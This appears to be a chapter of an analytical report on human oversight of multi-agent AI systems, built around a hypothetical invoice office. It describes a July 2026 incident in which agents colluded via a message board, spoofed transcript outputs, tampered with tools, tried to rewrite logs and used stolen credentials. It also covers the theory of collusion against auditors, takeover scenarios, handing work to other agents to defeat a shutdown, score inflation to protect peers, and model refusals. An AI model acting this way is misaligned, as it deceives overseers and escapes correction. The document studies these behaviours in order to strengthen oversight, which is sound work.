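Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and interviews at one point in time cannot show a decline. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people have weaker brain connectivity while writing essays with a language model, but this does not show that they become worse at supervising agents. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise as they happen. That difference may make adapting harder, but people could still manage it with better tools and training.

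Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could make itself worse. Developers often train models on people's approvals. Tired overseers approve reports that sound confident and are easy to skim, so training may reward agents for writing them, and such reports make the next overseer less careful. In the invoice office, the finance director might approve short reports faster than long ones. Agents that learned from these approvals would write shorter reports, which might omit the changed account number, even if nobody intended this. This is still a hypothesis, but a company could easily test it by checking whether its agents' reports become less detailed as its reviewers speed up.

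### Who controls the records

The July agents went some way towards the third step by altering some of their own transcripts. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, explains that an agent appeared to run one command while running another in the background. She says the cases they found looked like small and fairly obvious tests, aimed at the automated scorer. A human reading the transcript would have seen the same false entry. The agents also tried to rewrite their logs afterwards, but the investigators found no sign that they succeeded.

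What happened next is less clear. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes OpenAI's report that, between 13 and 19 July, agents gained "full administrator access to a research cluster". The outside investigation did not cover this, and OpenAI has published little about it. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, describes three successive groups of agents, the last of which took over part of OpenAI's systems while people there knew little about it. Patel thinks the public evidence is consistent with the agents having left copies of themselves running, though he doubts they did. The public record is so thin that it is consistent with many possibilities, so this is a reason to publish more about that week but not much evidence of a hidden group.

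GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the July agents ran on, did much of the analysis of the record. The investigators noticed no lies in its work, but Platformer reports that they could not rule out lies and were "not confident" that they would have spotted them.

The agents never controlled the means of correction. OpenAI could switch off its own computers, and Hugging Face locked out the intruders. Ordinary businesses are more likely to hand over that control than to lose it in an attack. The invoice company gives its agents access to the supplier file because they need to update it, and later to the payment log because someone has to keep it and the agents are already there. If agent 4 and the other agents can edit the only record of what agent 4 did, the company itself has completed the third step.

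### When safe agents make an unsafe group

In the fourth step, the group's goal changes. By enforcing rules on each other, agents can hold the group to a rule its principal never chose, and an isolated group's goals can drift. A company might hope to prevent this by testing each agent thoroughly before letting it join.

Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that this is not enough, because a group may lack safety properties that every member has. One such property is corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown. For example, each invoice agent might stop whenever it is told to, but first pass its unfinished work to another free agent. If the director stops agent 4 to prevent a payment, agent 7 takes over and makes the payment. Although every agent obeys, the director can prevent the payment only by stopping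 all of them.

A group can also do harm that isn't visible in any single step. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that the hacking group GTG-1002 had used its model Claude for espionage. The hackers had Claude break the operation into harmless-looking tasks, which they gave to other copies of the model, so a monitor that judged each task separately had little reason to object. People directed that attack, so it shows a weakness in monitoring, not an AI group changing its own goals.

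Anderson thinks that groups which form without permission will tend to have more ambitious goals than their members started with. An agent with a modest goal can often reach it alone, while one with an ambitious goal needs help and has reason to recruit. If developers then shut down the groups they notice, the persistent and well-hidden ones will survive. This reasoning is plausible, but Anderson acknowledges that the July agents offer mixed support for it at best. They looked for help because they were stuck, and their group formed again after OpenAI erased its first message board, but their goal was still only to pass a test.

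His other warning has better support. A model that generally behaves well may behave badly in a particular situation, and if thousands of copies meet that situation together, they could all change course at once without any long-held secret plan. Evidence that a model has no lasting hidden goal would not rule this out, though developers sometimes offer it as a reason to think the model safe. In July, nearly all the agents ran on the same model and faced the same kind of impossible task.

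### Going back

So far people have at least been able to stop agents. Even the most persistent agents have only rebuilt a message board or backed up some wiki pages.

The more immediate problem is the cost of switching the agents off. Suppose a clerk takes five minutes to check an invoice by telephone. At 1,000 invoices a month, replacing the agents would take 83 hours of work, or about half of one clerk's time. If cheap processing lets the company grow to 40,000 invoices a month, replacing them would take 3,333 hours, or 21 full-time clerks, whom the company would have to find and train while its suppliers wait for their money. The company still has the right to switch the agents off, but using that right becomes more expensive every year.

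### The case for AI checks and balances

Many people who take these dangers seriously still want AI systems to check one another, because they think it may be the only kind of checking that can keep up.

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, makes the case for mutual checking with an analogy borrowed from Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are honest, some flatter, and some want to steal the company. The child cannot judge a business plan, but could ask the candidates to find fault with one another's plans. If one candidate says that another plans to sell the factory to his own cousin, the child only has to find out who the buyer is.

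AI auditors could help people by looking for ways that another system's plan could go wrong. The auditors don't need to be more virtuous than the system they audit, because their training rewards something different. The audited system learns to give answers that people rate highly, while an auditor learns to show that a highly rated answer is misleading. Karnofsky suggests the same approach for security flaws. A system that wanted to exploit a flaw might keep quiet about it until it was useful, but one that does well in training only by finding flaws others have missed has much more reason to reveal it.

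Karnofsky sees two ways that using AI systems to check each other could fail. The auditors might gain more by cooperating with the systems they audit, and so not report the most important problems. Or the argument between two AI systems might become too difficult for people to judge, so that each accuses the other of deception and people cannot tell which is lying. His partial remedy is to use many different systems, some deliberately limited, so that a deceiver would have to fool all of them.

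Eric Drexler is more confident in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). Drexler thinks it is a mistake to picture "the AIs" as a single party facing humanity. People could divide a large task among specialised systems, much as an organisation does. Competing models would propose and criticise plans, and humans would choose between them with advice from other models. Specialised agents would carry out the chosen plan in small pieces, while other systems would check budgets, deadlines and rules, and report to people. No single part would have to be trustworthy, provided the parts do not collude.

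### Would the auditors collude?

A common argument is that AI systems assigned to check one another would collude once they became capable enough. If twenty very capable systems would all gain more by cooperating than by informing on one another, it is rash to assume that people can trap them into informing. The systems might not even need to exchange messages, because each could predict what the others would do. People could not join this bargain, because they cannot predict the systems nearly as well as the systems can predict one another.

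Suppose ten auditors notice the same deception. An auditor that exposes it gets a reward of 1. If all ten stay silent, the deception succeeds and each gets 20. If any auditor speaks up, those that stayed silent get nothing. An auditor therefore does better on average by staying silent whenever the chance that the other nine will all stay silent is above 5%.

Suppose each of the nine independently has a 90% chance of keeping quiet. All nine then do so 39% of the time (0.9⁹), and the tenth gains by joining them. At 70% each, all nine keep quiet only 4% of the time (0.7⁹), and the tenth does better by reporting. A fairly modest doubt about each colleague is therefore enough to break the conspiracy. But if the ten are copies of one model, an auditor that leans towards silence has good reason to think the others do too, and the chance that all nine keep quiet may be close to 100%. A bigger prize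 also makes joining more attractive. If success were worth 1,000 to each of them, even a 4% chance would be worth taking.

Drexler's answer is to keep that chance low by design, and his conditions for doing so make a useful test of the July incident.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | The July agents |
|---|---|---|
| There are few agents | There are many | About 1,200 used the board |
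| It works even if some refuse | A single refusal ruins it | Refusals had little effect |
| The agents are alike | Their histories and aims differ | Nearly all ran on one model and had similar tasks |
| They can talk freely | Messages can take only a few controlled routes | OpenAI meant them to work alone, but they built a message board |
| They meet repeatedly and see what others do | Each decides once and sees little | They worked together for days |
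| They all know that these things are true | They do not | Newcomers could read about it on the board |

Every row except the first favoured collusion, so July did not test anything like Drexler's design. It does weaken his claim that collusion "can readily be avoided" because developers already have practical reasons to limit communication and to start each system without memory of earlier problems. The July agents started with both restrictions, but their board gave them a way to talk and a shared memory. Drexler's conditions may work when they hold, but maintaining them means securing them against agents that are good at breaking security.

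The invoice office's current setup also differs from Drexler's approach in most rows of the table. To follow Drexler, the company would use one developer's model to prepare payments and another's to check them. The checking model would see only the invoice and the original contract, start afresh each time, and be unable to contact the first model. A third system would look for errors in old payments, and the finance director would decide disputed cases.

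### What 2026 added to each side

Anthropic's experiment is the strongest evidence for the optimists, since an AI classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. But it tested whether an AI checker can be competent, and the dispute is mostly about whether one would be loyal to humans. Nothing in the experiment gave the classifier a reason to side with the agent it was checking.

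Anderson describes another Anthropic experiment that is closer to this case. Several Claude agents shared a body of code, but each had instructions to convert it into a different programming language. Instead of banding together, they tried to stop and shut down one another, and some escalated to self-replicating malware. So copies of the same model do not automatically side with one another, and different assigned goals can be enough to set them at odds, as Drexler would expect. However, a company that sets agents at odds so that they will audit one another diligently may find that they sabotage one another instead.

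However, agents at more than one developer have now coordinated without permission. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. AI critics tested with simulated colleagues have also inflated scores to keep a peer running. Diversity may be harder to achieve than Drexler hopes, because models from different developers still share many of their errors. An auditor that can't see a problem because it shares the error is no more useful than one that has colluded to ignore it.

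OpenAI was not running its monitors on these tests, so no AI defender was watching on its side. The events of July showed that a company can have such a defence and leave it switched off, but not how well the defence would have worked. Reed Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, is therefore too harsh on the common idea that humanity will have plenty of its own AI to use against a rogue system, writing that it got a real-world test and "came up short".

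### How close did July come to a takeover?

Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier, the attack seemed "more than 50% of the way" to a complete takeover by AI.

Cotra's scale runs from a single agent that edits a test so that it passes to a group of agents that controls an AI company and, through it, much else. She places the events of July past the middle because of the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how long and ambitious their projects were, and how far they went to deceive the scorer. She is judging how far along the scale these events were, so placing them past the middle does not mean that a takeover was more likely than not.

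Cotra imagines the rest of the process beginning with a rogue deployment, in which agents keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. The agents weaken the monitoring that might find them and bring newer, more capable models into the group as the company develops them. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its work to AI, until the group effectively controls the business and the design of later models. By then, governments and armies may depend on those models as well. Cotra expects leading agents to be capable of a rogue deployment by about the end of February 2027, but she has not predicted a takeover by that date.

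Percentages suit this scale poorly because nobody knows how much the second half involves. Fooling a scorer is so different from seizing control of an army that a group could be very good at one and bad at the other. Cotra points out that the July agents weren't trying to hide from people. She finds this more concerning, because a future group that did try might leave no such warning. It could equally mean that we can learn little from July about how well agents would hide. Her short-term forecast is more useful than the 50% because events can prove it wrong.

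*Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argues that the alarm is overdone. It says that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly, that they followed a logical path to an outside server, and that frightened commentators were repeating the industry's own stories about how powerful its products are. Higgins is right about the restrictions, and AI companies do have something to gain from making their products seem powerful. But he puts "cheating" and "hacking" in quotation marks, as if the words were unfair, when the agents knew they were going beyond their task and used credentials they had no right to use. Tighter restrictions would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but wouldn't have changed what they were willing to do if they found a way out.

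Some insiders are as worried as Cotra. Platformer quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who fears that AI systems coordinate better than humans and much faster. Their speed is hard to dispute, since 53 agents had a working message board within three hours. It is less certain that they coordinate better, because they ignored one another's HOLDs, accidentally impersonated other agents, and spent days on a plan that could not have improved their scores.

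### Seized or handed over

Cotra describes a seizure of control, even if it takes months. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control that needs no rogue agents at all. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because these systems could not run without people. Employers need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people some influence even where they have no vote. If AI can do the work, institutions have less need to keep people satisfied, and dissatisfied people have less to withhold. The effects also spread between these systems, since a business that earns its money without workers can use that money to lobby for laws that suit it.

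An overseer should watch for different things in the two accounts. A seizure requires agents to coordinate and to hide, and may leave traces such as false log entries or an unexplained administrator account. A handover leaves no such traces, because people approve each stage without any agent deceiving them. They usually have good reasons, and every individual decision may be right. Anthropic reports that its business customers produce about 25% more code changes with the automatic approvals, so a manager who refused them would have to explain why rival companies were getting more done.

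The first two steps in the table are the best supported, and a handover needs them most. The later steps are easier to question, because voters can demand laws that keep people in charge of some decisions, and companies sometimes reverse a policy that has gone badly. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voters and companies will increasingly rely on AI to tell them when something has gone badly. That is a real difficulty, but people can notice that an institution has stopped serving them without understanding everything it does, as a supplier does when it hasn't been paid.

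A handover could also make a later seizure easier. To lock out the finance director today, the invoice agents would have to steal her password, and she would notice the next morning when she tried to log in. After she had spent two years approving every summary without reading it, they would no longer need her password, and she might not try to log in for weeks.

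## What an outside check needs: records, samples and reliable readers

Suppose the finance director does log in and asks whether the agents are still paying the right people. Agent 7 sends her a summary of last month, with 40,000 payments and no violations. This is little help, because an office that paid fraudsters every day could send the same summary. She needs evidence that the agents neither wrote nor selected. Since she cannot check every payment, she also needs a sensible way to choose a sample, and readers whose error rate she knows.

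### Who could have changed the record

Evidence about the £8,200 payment can come from several places, and some are much easier for the agents to falsify than others.

| Evidence | Who could falsify it | What it adds about the payment |
|---|---|---|
| A member's own report | The member that writes it | Agent 7 reports that someone checked the account |
| A log that members can edit | Any member with access | An entry mentions a telephone call to the supplier |
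| A log kept elsewhere | Its keeper, or an agent that supplies false entries | The bank has the account number and the time of payment |
| Direct observation of the effect | Someone who can deceive the observer | The supplier confirms whether the money arrived |

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence by the strongest opponent it can withstand. An agent's own account gets the lowest grade. The next grade is for logs that the agent cannot alter but the company running it can. A log gets a higher grade if an outside witness holds its fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents, because any later change to the log would change the code. The fingerprint cannot expose an entry that was false from the start, so the top grade goes to records that secure hardware produces and signs as the program runs.

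Several of the July agents found that they could edit the logs on their own virtual computers, but one concluded that these were "Not source of truth", since a scorer would probably use the transcripts OpenAI stored elsewhere. The agents then found a way to put false entries into those transcripts. In one test described by METR, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript recorded the output as "SPOOFTEST". The agent could not edit OpenAI's copy directly, but that copy recorded whatever the agent's tools returned, and the agent had tampered with the tools.

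The agents could not hide the steps they took to set up this trick, but METR's search still missed some cases, including one involving the agent that founded the message board.

Observing the effects avoids much of this difficulty. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access at about that time. To fake this agreement, the agents would have had to control two companies' records. But effects can take a long time to appear, as when a supplier waits weeks before asking about a missing payment. They also don't show how the mistake happened, so the director still needs the transcripts.

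An outside checker should be careful about how much weight to give the reasoning in agents' transcripts. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when this reasoning is the main clue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian report, adds that a group's decision may be spread over many agents, so that no single log contains all the reasoning behind it. For example, one agent might copy a new account number from an e-mail into the supplier file, and another might then pay the account on file. Someone who read only the second agent's transcript would find nothing wrong.

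### What the record leaves out

An authentic record can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a service that checked 3,413 web addresses for changes. In 74 cases, it stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. A fingerprint of such a reading would be correct, and a witness could vouch for it, but the reading would cover only the first part of the page. They therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what it left out and why.

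If agent 4 keeps the list from which the director picks payments to check, and omits the 40 bad ones, she will find no violations however many entries she examines. She should take the list from the bank instead, because the bank has a record of every payment that left the account, although it has no record of which ones the agents reviewed.

METR used one record to check another. It drew 100 messages at random from the agents' board and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The board was a less secure record, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages in any important way, but cannot rule it out.

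### The arithmetic of spot checks

Let *f* be the share of payments that are violations, and *d* the chance that a checker recognises a violation when looking at one. A payment drawn at random leads to a discovery with probability *f* × *d*, and to no discovery with probability 1 − *fd*. If the draws are independent, the chance of discovering nothing in *m* payments is (1 − *fd*)ᵐ. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore

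1 − (1 − *fd*)ᵐ.

If one payment in 1,000 is a violation and the checker recognises 80% of them, *fd* is 0.0008. A sample of 1,000 payments then has about a 55% chance of catching at least one violation. For a 95% chance, the director needs to sample 3,744 payments. Dividing 3 by *fd* gives a close approximation of the sample size needed for a 95% chance, in this case 3,750.

| Share of payments that are violations | Chance of catching one in 100 checks | Chance in 1,000 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
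|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | Over 99.9% | 74 |
| 1% | 55% | Over 99.9% | 373 |
| 0.1% | 8% | 55% | 3,744 |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 8% | About 37,400 |

The table assumes 80% recognition and a sample that is a small part of the total. When the sample is a large part of the total, somewhat fewer checks are enough.

Small audits find less than people might expect. In the month when the reviewers missed 8 frauds among 975 payments, an accountant who called the suppliers behind 30 of those payments would have had only a 22% chance of hearing about at least one of the frauds.

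Random samples work best for faults that are common and each do little harm. If 5% of payments go out with the wrong tax code, the director will soon notice, and she can fix the cause before the cost builds up. But if one payment empties the company's account and she checks 1,000 of the month's 40,000 payments, there is a 2.5% chance that her sample includes it and a 2% chance that she also recognises it. Even if she checked all 40,000, she would have a 20% chance of missing it, and by then the money would be gone. To prevent that kind of loss, she needs to be able to veto a payment before it goes out.

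She can also focus on the payments most likely to be bad. Suppose the month's 40 bad payments are all among the 400 that went to new account numbers. One in ten of these is bad, so checking 36 of them is enough for a 95% chance of catching one. She should identify the 400 by comparing the bank's records with an old copy of the supplier file that the agents cannot edit. She should also keep sampling the other payments, in case the agents learn which ones she watches or a new kind of fault appears elsewhere.

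The agents must not be able to find out in advance which payments the director will check. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, show mathematically that rare audits with large penalties can deter misconduct only if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agents cannot learn before they act which actions will be audited. Rare, severe audits are especially vulnerable to snooping, because an agent that knows it will not be audited no longer risks the large penalty. The director can protect her sample by drawing it after the payments have gone out, on a computer the agents cannot reach.

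### What finding nothing proves

Suppose an outside checker examines 1,000 payments and finds no violations. She can be fairly confident that less than about 0.37% of all payments are bad, because a higher share would have given her less than a 5% chance of finding none. But 0.37% of the month's 40,000 payments is about 150, and if each were for £8,200, the company would have lost more than £1.2 million that month.

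This reasoning depends on the 80% recognition rate. If that rate, *d*, is zero, the formula gives a zero chance of discovery for any sample size, so a clean result is no evidence. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a related result about AI systems that hide what they can do. If a system can exactly reproduce the behaviour of a less capable one wherever the evaluator can look, no evaluator who relies on behaviour can tell them apart. Harder tests do not help as long as the imitation remains exact.

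That condition is hard to meet, and a real agent may fail to meet it. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator can look only in certain places, so a new kind of evidence may expose the difference. For example, the supplier can still complain that the money never arrived, even if the transcript is perfectly written.

The checks themselves may also change the recognition rate. In Gans and Holden's model, more auditing deters some violations but leads the remaining violators to hide theirs better, so auditors may catch a smaller share of the violations that still occur. If the director doubles her sample and finds half as many frauds, the agents may be committing less fraud or hiding it better. To tell which, she has to measure *d* separately, on cases whose answers she already knows.

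### Who reads it all

METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged 2 million tokens (roughly 1.5 million words), someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each one and 130,000 hours for them all.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed teams of further agents. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI supplied free. OpenAI also raised their text-processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators also struggled to check.

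Some of the agents' analysis was wrong. One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but that people could not have done the work in the time available.

The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, a July agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had given the change a harmless-looking description. The analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first may have overstated the concern because the agent had approval from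 the message board.

The board consisted of the other attackers, so their approval was no excuse. An outside reader should apply the principal's standard, but the second analyst gave weight to the group's standard. It may have done so without being disloyal. Someone who reads a million words of an agent explaining itself may come to share its view, and these analysts ran on a model that some of the July agents also used.

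### How reliable are AI auditors?

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tried to measure the reliability of AI auditors, which METR had been forced to take on trust. They used MALT, METR's collection of transcripts of leading models attempting its software and research tasks. Human reviewers had labelled some of these transcripts for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson gave the transcripts to five models, including GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, and compared their verdicts with the human labels. They also used transcripts of agents that had behaved riskily while working for real users.

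With the auditors set so that they wrongly flagged 5% of harmless transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. All the auditors spotted one case in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a program but instead altered the grader's scoring function so that every answer would pass. This was not a hard test, because the agent had explained the change plainly in its reasoning. The sandbagging cases were somewhat artificial, because researchers had typically told a model to sabotage its task, then removed those instructions from its written reasoning.

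Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but are not yet suitable where someone must catch nearly every case. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose an auditor recognises 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of sound payments. If 5% of payments are violations, it will flag 8.75% of them all, made up of 4% that are real and 4.75% that are false alarms. The director can recover the true share with

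(share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recognition rate − false-alarm rate),

which gives (8.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 5%. She learns how common violations are, even though more than half the flags are wrong.

If only 0.1% of payments are violations, the auditor flags about 5.08% of them, compared with 5% if there were none. A tiny error in the estimated false-alarm rate would hide this difference. Among 40,000 payments, the auditor would correctly flag 32 and wrongly flag about 2,000, so a clerk would have to investigate roughly 62 false alarms for each real violation. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a much lower ratio for the study, 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. At a 5% false-alarm rate, that ratio would mean that about 3–4% of the transcripts contained misbehaviour, a rate few companies would tolerate for long in an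 invoice office.

Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 also refused to do the work. Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have got the models to do it, but they kept METR's wording so that their results would be comparable. The investigators of the July incident had a similar problem at first, when safeguards against hacking interfered with their analysis. A company should check before an emergency that its chosen reader will read the evidence.

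### Testing the readers

The director can estimate an AI reader's accuracy by testing it on cases whose answers people already know. She might take several hundred old payments, have an accountant check each one with the supplier, and add some realistic fakes. She would then compare the reader's verdicts with the known answers and calculate the recognition rate and false-alarm rate separately for each kind of violation, because a reader that is good at spotting duplicate invoices may still miss changed account numbers.

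A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reader's recognition rate. If the reader catches 16 of 20 known frauds, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. At 56%, the chance of catching a violation in the sample of 3,744 payments would be 88% instead of 95%. If the reader catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74–85%.

These tests need sound payments as much as fraudulent ones. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rosu and Wang trained an AI auditor to investigate models in which they had planted hidden behaviours. When they rewarded the auditor for alarming findings or for identifying a planted behaviour, it learned to report false alarms or state conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better, but the researchers still had to include models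 with nothing planted to keep false alarms low. The resulting auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, did slightly better on audit quality than the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

The known cases must also be about as hard as the real ones. Rosu and Wang note that, in earlier research, working auditing systems mostly failed against models that researchers had deliberately made hard to audit. A reader may catch every crude fake and still miss a careful one, so the director should treat its score on her tests as an upper estimate.

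To find out whether a reader is adopting the agents' viewpoint, she could show it the same payment twice, once with only the bank record and once with agent 4's explanation and its colleagues' approvals. If the reader often changes its judgement because the colleagues approved, it is partly repeating the group's verdict.

People need testing as well. A blog post by Vivian Voss describes a 2005 study in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe asked trained observers to search images for a target. They missed about 7% of targets when targets were common but 30% or more when they were rare, even after a warning about the effect. An accountant who sees one fraud in every 1,000 payments may do much worse than a test full of frauds would suggest. Mixing known frauds into the ordinary work would make frauds less rare and allow the accountant's performance to be measured under realistic conditions.

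#### Different readers, different evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander show how much an audit can miss when the auditor is built like the agent it audits. They assume that 90% of the auditor's misses have causes it shares with the agent, and that the company's internal team reports 60% of what the auditor finds. Of the faults the agent missed, the auditor then catches slightly under 10%, and only 5.9% reach anyone who can act. The 5.9% is illustrative because the inputs are assumed, not measured.

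Giving the readers different evidence often helps more than using models from different developers, since those models share many errors. Suppose 10% of bad payments come with a convincing false entry in the transcript, which fools everyone who reads it. Each transcript reader independently misses 20% of the rest, so it misses 28% overall. Two such readers both miss 13.6% of bad payments. Now suppose the director replaces one of them with someone who telephones suppliers. If that person also misses 28%, but for unrelated reasons, the pair misses 7.8%.

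Real mistakes are rarely so unrelated, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

### Signs of collusion inside the models

An agent chooses what it writes, but it probably has less control over its activations, the numbers its model computes as it processes text. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), a group at Oxford and University College London, tested whether activations can reveal collusion that no reader would find in the transcript. Their paper, *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, began with simulated committees of four agents. In some runs, two members first met in a private channel and agreed to steer the vote towards a bad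 option. The researchers used the activations from 50 such scenarios to train a probe that gives an agent a higher score the more its activations resemble those of a colluding agent.

One suspicious score may mean little, so the researchers combined the scores across the group. One method subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the four agents score 2.1, 1.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8, which suggests that a pair stands apart from the others. Scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give only 0.2. Another method measures how similar the agents' activations are, without using the scores.

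The researchers then tested the probes on blackjack, which was not in the training data. One agent counted cards and told its partner when to raise its bets through ordinary table talk, using a code the two had invented beforehand. On each of four models, the best method had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen game with collusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

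Models that read the table talk did far worse. Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 games with collusion after seeing some examples of collusion from the committees. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, honest or not, when the researchers told it to look for suspicious behaviour.

The blackjack result is striking, but it was the best case. In other new settings, such as sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation, the best method on one model caught only 38% of colluding groups when the researchers allowed it to wrongly flag 1% of honest ones. If 10 groups out of 1,000 were colluding, it would flag about 4 of them along with about 10 honest ones. Different methods did best on different tasks, and no method is known in theory to be best for all of them, so a company would have to choose one before knowing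 what kind of collusion it faced.

The probes did worst on the kind of collusion that most resembles the invoice office. Rose and colleagues applied them to the game by Shi and colleagues in which two agents accept each other's work without seeing the full log. Nobody tells these agents to collude, but at least one did so in 229 of 480 rounds. The agents put it into words in only 2 of those 229, so reading the transcripts for an admission would have found almost nothing. The best probe method scored only 0.73, and three of the five did no better than chance. This may be because the probes had learned to recognise agents following an instruction to collude. It is also unclear whether the agents were colluding deliberately or just judging badly, and if they were judging badly, there may have been no hidden plan to detect.

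Agents that know about the probes may be harder to catch. Rose and colleagues cite a later study in which probes could still rank colluding groups above honest ones when the agents knew about the monitoring. At a fixed alarm threshold, however, the probes sometimes caught far fewer colluding groups.

Watching the same group for longer could help, but repeated tests make false accusations more likely. If the director runs a test with a 1% false-alarm rate every day, she has a 97% chance of accusing an honest group at least once in a year. Rose and colleagues describe a method that limits this risk by keeping a running total. The total starts at 1, and each day the monitor multiplies it by a number that is higher when the evidence of collusion is stronger. The monitor must choose these numbers so that they average no more than 1 when the group is honest. The chance that an honest group's total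 ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. The researchers have not yet tested the method on a large scale.

The probes take fairly little compute to run, but they need access to the model's activations. The invoice company would have that access if it ran a model with publicly available weights on its own computers. If it rents its agents over the internet, only the developer can see the activations, so the company has to rely on the developer to check them carefully and report what it finds.

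## Who holds the outside check: auditors, developers and the law

The developer that rents out the invoice agents wants to keep its customers, so it would rather report that the agents are honest. Good records and a skilled reviewer may achieve little if the reviewer benefits from finding no problems. Some of the best evidence on how much this conflict of interest matters comes from an experiment with factories in India.

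### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator, which could fine the plant or close it. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happened when plants no longer chose or paid their own auditors.

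The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers chose about half of them at random, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the work. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more. Audits at the other plants continued as before.

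At those other plants, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they presumably attracted less attention from the regulator. The new arrangement cut false reports by 80%. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully at the plants with the new terms, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

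Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants. An honest report carried the most risk for those plants because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

The researchers made the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. The changes probably depended on one another. For example, a flat fee does little if the plant can pay the auditor on the side, and repeated readings do little if auditors still win business by being lenient. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

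### How an audit becomes a formality

Under the old system, audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Anyone who filed a false report could lose the right to work as an auditor. But plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator did not trust the reports and barely reviewed them, and the industry went to court to abolish the audits on the grounds that nobody followed them up.

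An overseer needs access to the evidence, independence from those being judged, the competence to understand what they find, enough time, and the authority to stop the system or have someone else stop it. In Gujarat, the regulator had authority and the auditors had access and competence, but the auditors lacked independence and their fees did not cover the time a real audit took. Everyone could complete their part of the process without learning how much the plants polluted.

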